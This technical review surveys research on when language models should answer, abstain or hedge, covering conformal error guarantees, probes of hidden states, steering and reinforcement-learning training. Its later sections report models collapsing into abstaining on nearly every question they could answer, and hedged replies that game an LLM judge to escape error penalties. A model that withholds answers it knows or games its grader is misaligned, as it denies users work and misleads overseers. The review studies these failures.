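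Even a perfect filter must trade the number of questions answered against the error rate. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) gives the maximum share of questions a model can answer, which is the share it gets right before filtering divided by 1 minus the target error rate. A model that is right 62% of the time can therefore answer at most 0.62/0.95, or about 65%, of questions if 5% of the answers it gives are allowed to be wrong.

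The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that new questions come from the same source as the practice ones and that the model hasn't changed. If users move from general trivia to wholesale flour prices, the guarantee no longer holds. *SConU* warns that existing methods often miss questions that don't fit the practice data, which can leave the error rate with no limit, and proposes a statistical test to detect them.

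Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. If 5% of the displayed answers are birthdays and 60% of those are wrong, the overall error rate can still be 5%, provided that only about 2% of the other answers are wrong. The error rate also depends on how answers are graded, which for the trivia questions was by how closely they resembled the reference. The procedure in the main proof uses a stricter limit when there are many candidate thresholds to try, but the tested procedure was looser. With a 5% target on common-sense questions, it found a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%. This is some reason to distrust a threshold that barely qualifies on a weak model.

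### Giving a vaguer answer

Withholding an answer discards whatever the model did know. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, describes a system that gives a less specific answer instead. The system samples 100 answers to a question, groups them by meaning and starts with the largest group. It then adds the groups closest in meaning, and a language model writes a statement that covers them all. The system uses practice questions to determine how much of the sample the statement must cover to meet an accuracy target, with a guarantee like the one above.

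If a model is asked for the largest city in the United States, it might mostly answer Los Angeles and sometimes New York or Chicago. The system would then reply "a coastal city", which is true of New York, the correct answer. When the system was asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, it first answered Kyiv, which is wrong. Its less specific answer, a major center in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong, but the even broader answer that followed, a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine, was right.

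Jiang and colleagues compared giving vaguer answers with abstaining on two sets of factual questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On the harder set, where the model was rarely confident, the vaguer answers were right much more often than the few answers an abstaining system gave. But vaguer answers were easier to get right, because the grader accepted any statement consistent with the reference answer. By a separate measure, the replies became steadily less informative as they became vaguer.

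Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the user needs. "Somewhere between 40 and 80 cents" might do for someone planning a bakery's budget, but not for someone checking an invoice. A vague answer is also a poor response when the question is missing information. If a user asks who won the deciding match, "a European team" is less helpful than asking which match they mean.

### What a single number leaves out

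A confidence report has the same weakness with question gaps. If "the deciding match" has three equally likely readings, an honest confidence in any one winner is 0.33, and it could be the same for a half-remembered flour price. Asking the user would help only with the match, but a confidence threshold treats both cases the same way. Damani and colleagues note that their theory doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty, and their reward wouldn't train a model to report them separately.

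This problem occurs in practice. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that the bank Capital One uses for its customer-support agents. The filter uses the internal activations of a Llama model and shows 70.1% of the answers, of which 95% are correct. This is a strong result, though the data are private. In one example, the question is about the payment deadline for "Card Type A", which has several subtypes, each with its own documents. The agent could clear this up by briefly naming the subtype, but the filter can only show or hide the answer.

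Adding a second number that measures how incomplete the request is, as Matsnev did, would address this. The system would then have a selector again, with a rule for choosing among several response types.

### Whether stated confidence follows the truth

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Kumaran told each model only afterwards that it could either commit to its answer, which a user would see, or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The probabilities of the answer tokens showed no such gap.

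Part of the gap could be an artifact. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, its confidence will predict abstention very well, even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that don't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). It seems to measure how ready the model is to commit to its answer. If so, a model that is ready to commit to a false answer will report high confidence in it, and the answer will pass the filter.

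The objection applies mainly to confidence numbers that models give without special training. None of the eight models had been trained for this experiment to report confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues' reward is designed for such training, although the results from Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest that it doesn't always work. Stated confidence also picked out right answers better than chance. In reasoning models it beat token probabilities in four of seven comparisons, probably because a model that has reasoned its way to an answer gives that answer a high probability whether or not it is right. A filter can also use a probe instead of stated confidence.

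Kumaran tried probes too, on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Just after the model had answered, and before it was told that it could abstain, a probe of its hidden states predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, the AUROC for correctness was 0.53. On these multiple-choice questions, a filter would have had almost no information about correctness until the model had answered.

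## Whether a model can tell in advance that it will be wrong

A selector that picks a response type before the model writes anything can use only the prompt and what the model has computed from it, while a filter applied afterward can also use the answer. Choosing first can therefore work only if the model's internal state already differs between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong. Experiments have found such a difference, but it tends to shrink when a model reasons for longer, and it is smallest for confident errors.

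### Linear probes and AUROC

The usual tool for measuring this is a linear probe. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. Researchers take one of these lists, usually from the end of the prompt, and give each number a weight. The probe multiplies the numbers by their weights, adds a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

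P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Researchers have the model answer a set of questions, grade the answers, and use the grades to set the weights. They then test the probe on new questions. The language model itself doesn't change. If the probe scores well, the hidden state contains information about whether the model will answer correctly, but the model may not use it.

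Most studies score probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a selector, a more practical measure is the share of wrong answers it withholds when a developer sets its threshold to withhold a given share of right answers, such as 10%. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves with equal spread, this measure can be calculated from AUROC.

| AUROC | Wrong answers withheld |
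|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 85% |

An AUROC of 0.7 is clearly better than chance, but at this cost it leaves about seven in ten errors in place.

### Predicting success on mathematics and code

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, attempted each mathematics or programming problem five times, and the smaller models attempted each one 50 times. The probes used hidden states from the fixed markers that chat software adds between the user's message and the reply, so the model had processed the whole problem but written nothing.

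For single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words in the problem and 0.61 for the problem's length alone. The hidden states therefore contained information that wasn't obvious from the wording. The probe's advantage was smaller on programming. For one small coding model, the probe scored 0.91 and the word classifier 0.86. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the word classifier scored slightly higher than the probe, 0.83 to 0.81.

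The probes were better at estimating how hard people find a problem than how often the model solves it. On about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, their estimates of human difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the real ratings. For the model's own success rate, the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64. Still, the probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, so they detect something beyond human difficulty.

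GPT-OSS-20B can reason with low, medium or high effort, which let Lugoloobi and colleagues test how reasoning affects the signal. The table gives averages over three sets of mathematics problems. The model counted as right if the most common of its five answers was right.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, nonlinear probe | AUROC, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
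| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe performs worse as the model improves. By the bell-curve conversion, withholding 10% of the right answers at low effort would remove about 9 right answers and 6 wrong ones per 100 problems. At high effort, it would again remove about 9 right answers but fewer than 2 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than about five times the points a right answer earns.

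Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest, based on the nonlinear probe's score of 0.76, that the signal is still there at high effort but in a form that a linear probe can't easily extract. The evidence for this is thin. The nonlinear probe's score fell and then rose again, which could be noise. When the probes were used to predict success rates on the competition problems instead, the nonlinear probe's correlation at high effort was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear one. A simpler explanation is that the longer a model reasons, the more its success depends on steps it hasn't taken yet, which is the reason Davidov and colleagues gave for delaying the choice.

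Some of these results could still reflect superficial features, such as length if longer problems are harder. *Confidence is Not Competence* (Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by using 423 problems that a model had solved and 423 that it hadn't, with the same mix of topics and nearly the same lengths. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt classified about 74% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and more complex probes did no better. The linear probe's accuracy was 54% a tenth of the way through the prompt and 65% at the halfway point, so the signal builds up as the model processes the question.

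Sanyal and colleagues then pushed the hidden states in the direction that the probe associated with solvable problems, and in the opposite direction, but the model's solutions didn't change. The model's assessment of whether it can solve a problem therefore seems to have little influence on the solution it writes. An outside selector can still use the assessment, because it only has to measure it.

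### Hard questions and failing attempts

A probe can predict errors just by recognizing hard questions. This is somewhat useful, since a system that declines hard questions will make fewer mistakes. But recognizing hard questions may not require access to the model's hidden states, and a probe that does only this can't tell which attempt at a hard question will fail.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to separate the two. The experiment used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. For each question, the model had to decide from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, so it acted slightly later than a selector that chooses before writing. Kirin kept only the attempts in which the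 model hadn't stated an answer by then.

The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, while the probabilities of the tokens written so far scored only 0.515. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and gave the comparison method simple facts about each one, such as length and the number of steps in the proof. This method scored 0.681, and the hidden states scored 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the gain of about 0.05 could have been due to chance.

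Kirin compared right and wrong attempts at the same question to hold difficulty constant. The probe gave the right attempt a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was measuring more than difficulty. But a simple classifier given only the text did about as well, at 75%. In most pairs the wrong attempt reached its conclusion sooner, and nearly all of the probe's success came from those pairs. The early text may therefore show that the model is rushing, which would help a system that lets the model start reasoning. The prompt alone predicted little beyond difficulty.

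The early signal also added little once the system had several finished answers. Kirin sampled four answers to each question and built a baseline from their agreement, their lengths and token probabilities, and the facts about the question. Adding the early probe changed the area under the risk-coverage curve, which summarizes the error rate at every level of coverage, by −0.0004 (95% interval −0.0014 to 0.0005). A test on school mathematics gave a similar result. The early probe's advantage is that it does not require generating those answers.

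The probe still had some ability to detect errors when the samples all agreed. Of 1,855 answers that matched all the other usable answers to the same question, 36 were wrong, and the probe separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69. By the same conversion, catching about 10 of those 36 errors would mean withholding about 180 right answers, which would be justified only if the penalty for mistakes were very high.

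### Whether confidence causes abstention

A probe can find a signal that plays no part in the model's choice. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models actually use their confidence to decide when to abstain. The experiment had four phases:

1. GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option and adjusted these figures to match its accuracy on other questions.
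2. It answered the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.
3. The researchers changed the hidden states of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise or lower its confidence.
4. They told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

A model's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain in the second. The effect of confidence was about ten times that of question difficulty or any other factor tested, and GPT-4o behaved roughly as if it answered only when its confidence was at least 77%. The third phase showed that the link was causal. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when the researchers lowered its confidence by the largest amount they tested, and on 7.0% when they raised it.

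The fourth phase showed that models also respond to a stated threshold, though not accurately. With a stated threshold of about 46%, GPT-4o still abstained half the time when its confidence was 80%. Gemma rarely abstained at most thresholds until the researchers reworded the instructions. This is another reason to apply the threshold in code.

These models used their confidence to decide when to abstain, but they didn't decide well. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. Given the option, it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. Per 100 questions, abstaining removed about 23 wrong answers and 34 right ones. Abstaining on the same number at random would have removed about 21 wrong answers and 36 right ones. The prompt included a warning to encourage caution, which said that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had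 one.

Steering Gemma's confidence also did little to separate wrong answers from right ones. Moving it from the highest setting to the lowest removed about 29 wrong answers and 30 right answers per 100 questions. When Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma's hidden states just before it answered, they could predict whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59.

At the end of the question, before Gemma had processed the options, the probes could predict almost nothing about its confidence from its hidden states. After the options, the hidden states accounted for 58% of the variation in its probability-based confidence. Kumaran and colleagues describe a two-stage process in which the model evaluates the possible answers and then compares its confidence with a threshold.

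If models generally form a candidate answer before deciding whether to give it, a selector should act after the candidate forms. It can still act before the model writes anything, because the candidate can exist in the hidden states. But a selector that judged only the topic or wording of a question would miss the signal the model uses. The multiple-choice format exaggerates the effect, since a model can't be confident in an option it hasn't seen. With an open question, such as one about the price of flour, the model may start retrieving a candidate while still processing the question.

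### How familiar names switch off refusals

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is in effect a built-in selector. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how they affect one another. They found "can't answer" features that are active by default and push the model to say that it lacks the information. When the question is about someone or something well known, "known entity" features become active and suppress the "can't answer" features.

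The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model quite consistently answered that he plays chess. These features therefore help determine whether the model answers or abstains, and they act before it writes its first word.

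The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features but the model has learned little else about the person. The model then produces a plausible answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them made the model decline to answer. Similarly, a model trained on many mentions of the Rungis market might treat the flour question as familiar and invent a price.

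This explains how a first stage can fail while working as it normally does, but doesn't show how often that happens. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

### Errors that look like knowledge

Confident errors are likely to make up a growing share of models' mistakes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that as models admit uncertainty more often, their remaining errors are mostly ones they state without doubt, which are the hardest to detect from uncertainty signals in the output.

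Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer an explanation for why such errors are hard to find. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near Chicago may use that association to complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The researchers count the first answer as correct, while the second is wrong. The model's internal process is much the same in both cases, but it is different when the model knows nothing about a person and guesses a city.

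They tested this on 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the computation and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from right answers in Llama-3-8B.

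| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

By the bell-curve conversion, if the best probe withheld 10% of right answers, it would catch 79% of the unassociated errors but only 28% of the associated ones, even though Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind. Because of how the errors were sorted, associated errors depend on the subject's name, as right answers do, so some overlap is inevitable. But the sorting did not use the answer's probability, which still detected associated errors no better than chance.

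Training a model to refuse had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new unassociated errors but 28% of associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% of right answers it refused. Training directly on associated errors raised their refusal rate to only 33%.

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes overall, but the share was about 29% for the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and about 1% for those with the fewest. A test of mostly obscure facts will therefore make a selector look better than it would on the subjects people usually ask about.

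### Pushing a model toward abstention

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether pressure would change models' confident errors. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions from PopQA, allowing "I don't know" as an answer, and collected one main answer and five randomly sampled answers to each question. If none of the six answers was correct, they called the main answer an uncertain error when at most two of the samples repeated it, and a confident error when at least four did.

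They then shifted each model's hidden states toward those typical of questions it couldn't answer. They kept the shift small enough that it barely changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The table shows the increase in abstention in percentage points.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 3 |
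| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The push turned many uncertain errors into abstentions but hardly affected the confident ones. In Llama, it affected correct answers slightly more often than confident errors. At the strongest setting, abstention on Llama's confident errors did rise by 40 points, but it also rose by 33 points on questions the model had answered correctly. A random push of the same size raised abstention on uncertain errors by 1 to 9 points, so some of those answers were easy to change.

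Pushing the models in a direction based only on wrong answers might work better, but Sadeghi and Becker didn't try this. Their direction mainly reflected the difference between questions a model would decline and questions it would answer correctly, because the models abstained on most of the questions. Cheang and colleagues trained a model on the hard errors using a different method, and the improvement was small.

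### How many errors a first stage could catch

The same experiment allows a rough estimate of what a first stage could achieve. Sadeghi and Becker measured the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Software can usually compute this from the prompt alone, before choosing a token. They set the threshold so that about 90% of right answers fell below it, which means the system would withhold about one right answer in ten. The last column combines their detection rates with the number of errors of each kind.

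| Model | Uncertain errors caught | Confident errors caught | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% of 180 | 22% of 259 | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63% of 123 | 24% of 83 | 47% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88% of 328 | 41% of 576 | 58% |

A first stage of this kind would catch about half of the errors that remained after the models had abstained on 57% to 78% of the questions. This estimate excludes errors that exactly three samples repeated and errors where at least one of the six answers was right. A probe of the hidden states didn't help much with the harder cases, since neither the probe nor a combination of the probe and entropy was better than entropy alone at distinguishing uncertain errors from confident ones.

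Cheang and colleagues' results give a similar figure. They trained a probe on both kinds of error together, and its AUROC of about 0.8 corresponds to catching 46% of errors while withholding a tenth of the right answers. On mathematics, the linear probes for GPT-OSS-20B would catch about 43% of errors at low reasoning effort and 22% at high effort, with the same share of right answers withheld. A reasonable estimate is therefore that a first stage can now catch at most half of the errors on short factual questions if it may withhold no more than a tenth of the right answers. For confident errors alone, it can catch between about a fifth and two-fifths. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also withhold more right answers, and a better signal could raise these figures.

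Sampling more answers wouldn't catch most of the rest, because a confident error is by definition one the model repeats, but a different model might. Gemma also made a confident error on 51% of the questions where Llama did, while Qwen did on only 17%, partly because Qwen made fewer confident errors. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources, such as retrieved documents. A selector that defers only when it detects doubt would rarely trigger that check on a confident error, so the system would need another trigger, such as a rule that it must always look up prices.

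## Whether training makes the selector collapse

A first stage that could catch half of a model's errors is useless if its selector collapses in training. Researchers have trained models that collapsed into abstaining on every question and others that collapsed into never abstaining. The risk of collapse is greatest when reinforcement learning trains the choice itself, as it can when the model states its choice in a special token.

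### How group-based training works

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own replies. The model writes a reply, a grader scores it, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Most of the experiments described here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of replies to one prompt, often eight, by random sampling.
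2. The grader gives each reply a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.
3. The software compares each reply with its group by computing an advantage, which is (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. It makes every token more likely in replies with a positive advantage and less likely in replies with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.
5. A further term, the KL penalty, grows as the model's probabilities move away from the original model's, and so pulls the model back toward its starting point.

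Suppose two of eight replies are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right reply has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight replies get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If none of the eight replies is an abstention, the comparison can't show whether abstaining would have scored better.

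### A choice token outweighed by a long reply

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, instead trained a selector to choose between a short solution and long reasoning for mathematics problems. The model begins each reply with a "short" or a "think" token and continues in that style. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on matched pairs of short and long solutions, so that it could write both. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct short reply, slightly less for a correct long one, and −1 for a wrong reply in either style.

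Standard GRPO averages the training signal over all the tokens in a reply. When T tokens follow the choice token, the choice has a weight of 1/(T + 1). That is 1/201 if 200 tokens follow and 1/8,001 if 8,000 do, about 40 times less. With these weights, the model almost stopped using long reasoning within 120 updates, producing fewer than 10 long replies per batch of 1,024.

Fang and colleagues blame the unequal weights, but the weights alone don't explain why the short style came to dominate. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if the short replies did better than average, the long ones did worse by the same total. Both effects move the model toward short replies, and unequal weights change only how fast it moves. That difference in speed makes a drift toward short replies hard to undo. For the same difference in reward, a model that writes 99% short replies moves back about 28 times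 more slowly than one that writes 99% long replies. Differences in length within each style can also add a bias. If right answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones, successes count for more than failures, which could favor the short style.

The repair gives the choice token its own term:

training signal = α × (signal for the choice token) + (1/T) × (sum of the signals for the other tokens)

Fang and colleagues set α to 1/1,000 for both styles. This raises the weight of the choice in an 8,000-token reply but lowers it in a 200-token reply, so the repair works by making the weights equal rather than increasing the choice's importance. Setting α to 0.5 made the selector change faster, but the model could then assign a problem to long reasoning because early short attempts failed, before training could improve its short answers.

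After the repair, the model used long reasoning more often on harder problems. The table compares it with the original model, which always reasoned at length.

| Problems | Long replies after training | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 100% | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| MATH-500 | 52% | 81.8% | 86.1% |
| Minerva Algebra | 26% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
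| GSM8K (school) | 13% | 84.2% | 83.5% |

The same imbalance could affect a selector that chooses between answering and abstaining. "I don't know" is only a few tokens long, so averaging would give the choice to abstain far more weight than the choice to give a long answer.

Later designs also train the choice separately. In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about documents with or without reasoning first. Under plain GRPO, the model soon stopped reasoning on every question. To prevent this, they gave the choice token its own reward. Early in training, this reward was higher when the two modes were nearly equally likely, which kept both in use. Later, it was higher when the model strongly favored one mode, with extra weight for the mode that produced more right answers. They also had to guard against small samples. If 13 of 15 replies with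 reasoning are right, and the only reply without reasoning is also right, comparing accuracy rates would favor not reasoning because of a single reply.

In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train only the first token. For each problem, they force half of the replies to use long reasoning and half to answer directly, then count the right answers in each half. This way, both options are compared even if the model would almost never choose one of them. They didn't test abstention, but the same method would force the model to answer every question in some of its replies, so that training could take into account answers the model knows but usually withholds.

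### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, describe a collapse caused by the rewards themselves. They trained models on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, with TruthRL's three-way reward (+1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, −1 for a wrong answer). Abstentions rose quickly while accuracy fell, a pattern they call the abstention trap.

Suppose a model replies to the flour question eight times, with seven wrong prices and one "I don't know". The average reward is −7/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. The advantages are

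abstention: (0 + 7/8) / (√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

each wrong price: (−1 + 7/8) / (√7/8) = −1/√7 ≈ −0.38

The abstention is strongly reinforced, as it should be when the model doesn't know the price. But it would be reinforced just as strongly if abstaining earned −0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. In a group with only wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets the same reinforcement however slightly its reward exceeds the reward for an error.

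Gao and colleagues sampled eight replies per question from two models. Among the groups of replies from which a model could learn about abstaining, the most common kind had wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. Early training therefore pushes mainly toward abstention. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so it also starts to decline questions that it could have learned to answer. In the most extreme run, with batches of 64 questions, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained every time. Every reply then earned zero, and the model stopped learning.

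A right-or-wrong reward causes the opposite collapse, in which the model stops abstaining. If abstentions and wrong answers both earn 0, an abstention never has a positive advantage, and it has a negative one whenever another reply in the group is right. Abstention fell to zero early in training and stayed there after Gao and colleagues switched to a reward that favors abstaining on hard questions, because the model's sampled replies included no abstentions to reinforce.

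Their own method, KARL, sets the reward separately for each group of eight replies. If at least one reply is right, right answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. To avoid the trap, the first stage of training uses this reward for half of the questions and the right-or-wrong reward for the other half. The second stage uses the KARL reward for all questions. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, with average scores for two penalties.

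| Reward used in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Average score, λ = 1 | Average score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.17 | −1.83 |
| Right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | +0.13 | −1.19 |
| Three-way | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +0.23 | −0.11 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +0.26 | −0.24 |

Gao and colleagues consider KARL the best compromise, but whether it is depends on the penalty for wrong answers. KARL produces about 8 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones per 100 questions than the three-way reward, so it scores higher only if a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the three-way reward abstained on 83.0% of the questions, which looks close to a collapse. It still scored 0.07 at λ = 1, compared with 0.02 for the KARL version, because the KARL version got 24.2% of the questions wrong.

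KARL produces more errors partly because its reward favors answering even when the model is unlikely to be right. Suppose the other seven replies in a group are all answers, each with probability p of being right. Abstaining earns +1 if all seven are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁷, and −1 otherwise. Answering earns +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Answering is therefore better when p > (1 − p)⁷, which gives a threshold of about 0.2. The threshold rises as abstentions replace some of the other answers, but it starts far below the 0.8 threshold that a penalty of 4 would give.

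### Adjusting the reward for each question

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found a clearer case of collapse in agents that search Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.05. An agent given reinforcement learning without preparatory training ended up abstaining 99.9% of the time, for an average reward of about 0.05. With no reward for abstaining, the same kind of agent got 49.3% of the questions right, so always abstaining was far from the best policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents drift toward abstaining because it is easier than a long search. An agent that first had supervised training on 5,000 example searches abstained on only 44.1% of questions, even when abstaining earned 0.8.

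Their fix sets the reward for abstaining according to how often an earlier version of the agent solved the question. With their preferred setting, the reward is about 0.21 for a question the agent solved 30% of the time and about 0.45 for one it almost never solved. A second term lowers the reward when a batch contains too many abstentions and raises it when there are too few. With this fix but no preparatory training, the agent abstained on 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right.

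*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three-way reward and changes only the abstention's advantage. After the usual calculation, it adds 1 − 2s, where s is the share of the group's answers that are right. Changing the reward instead would also shift the group average and weaken the signal for right answers on hard questions, where they are rare. But in the flour-price example, all seven answers are wrong, so s is 0 and the abstention's advantage rises from 2.65 to 3.65. This strengthens the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap.

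The evidence for this method is thin. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 questions, with one run per setting. Their method had a better abstention score than the plain three-way reward on only 17 of 31 test sets, and average accuracy was almost the same. When they used 0.3 times the adjustment, both accuracy and abstention scores collapsed. It's hard to see why a weaker adjustment would cause a collapse when the full adjustment and no adjustment didn't, so chance may have a large effect on single runs like these.

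### Text that drifts away from the choice

After training, the mix of response types can also look healthy even though the text no longer matches those types. Gao and colleagues found that using a language model to judge whether replies were correct, wrong or abstentions encouraged ambiguous replies. A reply that suggested an answer while expressing doubt could pass as correct if the answer was right and as an abstention if it wasn't, so it escaped the penalty for errors. For their evaluations, they first used software to search for phrases such as "I don't know", then sent only the remaining replies to the judge.

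Some replies still mixed the two types. One test question was about what would happen after farmers hunted the hawks that were eating their chickens. The correct option is that mice and rats would increase. After three-way training, Llama replied that the number of chickens would probably increase, "but I don't know the exact outcome". The software counts this as an abstention even though the user receives an answer, so the error rates for models trained this way may be slightly too low.

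Reinforcement learning also changed the text that followed the tokens in Thinkless. On the AIME problems, where the trained model always chose "think", its replies averaged 7,099 tokens, compared with 18,063 for the original model. The reward favored short correct answers, and Fang and colleagues say this also made the long style more compact. Accuracy barely changed, so the drift was harmless here, but "think" no longer selected the same kind of reply as at the start. Liu and Honavar found drift in the other direction, from no-think toward think. Training only the first token, as Kim and colleagues do, removes the direct pressure on the rest of the text, but that text could still change because the same parameters produce both.

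### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent a collapse

The KL penalty is supposed to stop a model from moving too far from its original behavior. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proved that this penalty can fail exactly when a selector collapses.

Let a be the probability that the model answers a given question, and let v = ln(a / (1 − a)) be the log odds of answering, which training adjusts. Answering has an expected score of m = p(1 + λ) − λ, as before, and abstaining scores 0. The average score on the question is a × m. A small change in v changes a by a(1 − a) times as much, so the push from the reward is

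a(1 − a) × m

The pull from the KL penalty toward the original log odds v₀ is

a(1 − a) × β(v₀ − v)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Both contain the factor a(1 − a), which shrinks toward zero as the model stops answering. The table shows this for a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, with λ = 4 and β = 0.001. The model originally answered with a probability of 0.88, and both forces favor answering.

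| Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00007 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.000001 |

The total KL penalty is also limited. If this model never answered, the penalty would be 0.001 × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.002 points per question. That is far less than the 2.75 points the model loses on average by answering a question with a 25% chance of being right. A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the model stopped answering, but standard training doesn't use that version.

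These formulas explain why a collapsed model recovers so slowly, but not why it would stop answering a question that it gets right 90% of the time. If training could adjust the log odds of each question separately, the model would keep answering that question, because m is positive and so the reward favors answering. Che and colleagues prove that such a model would end up close to the ideal threshold. But real models use the same parameters for all questions. Che and colleagues study a simplified selector in which the log odds for every question include a shared constant. If most training questions lose points when answered, training lowers the constant, which also lowers the log odds of answering the questions worth answering.

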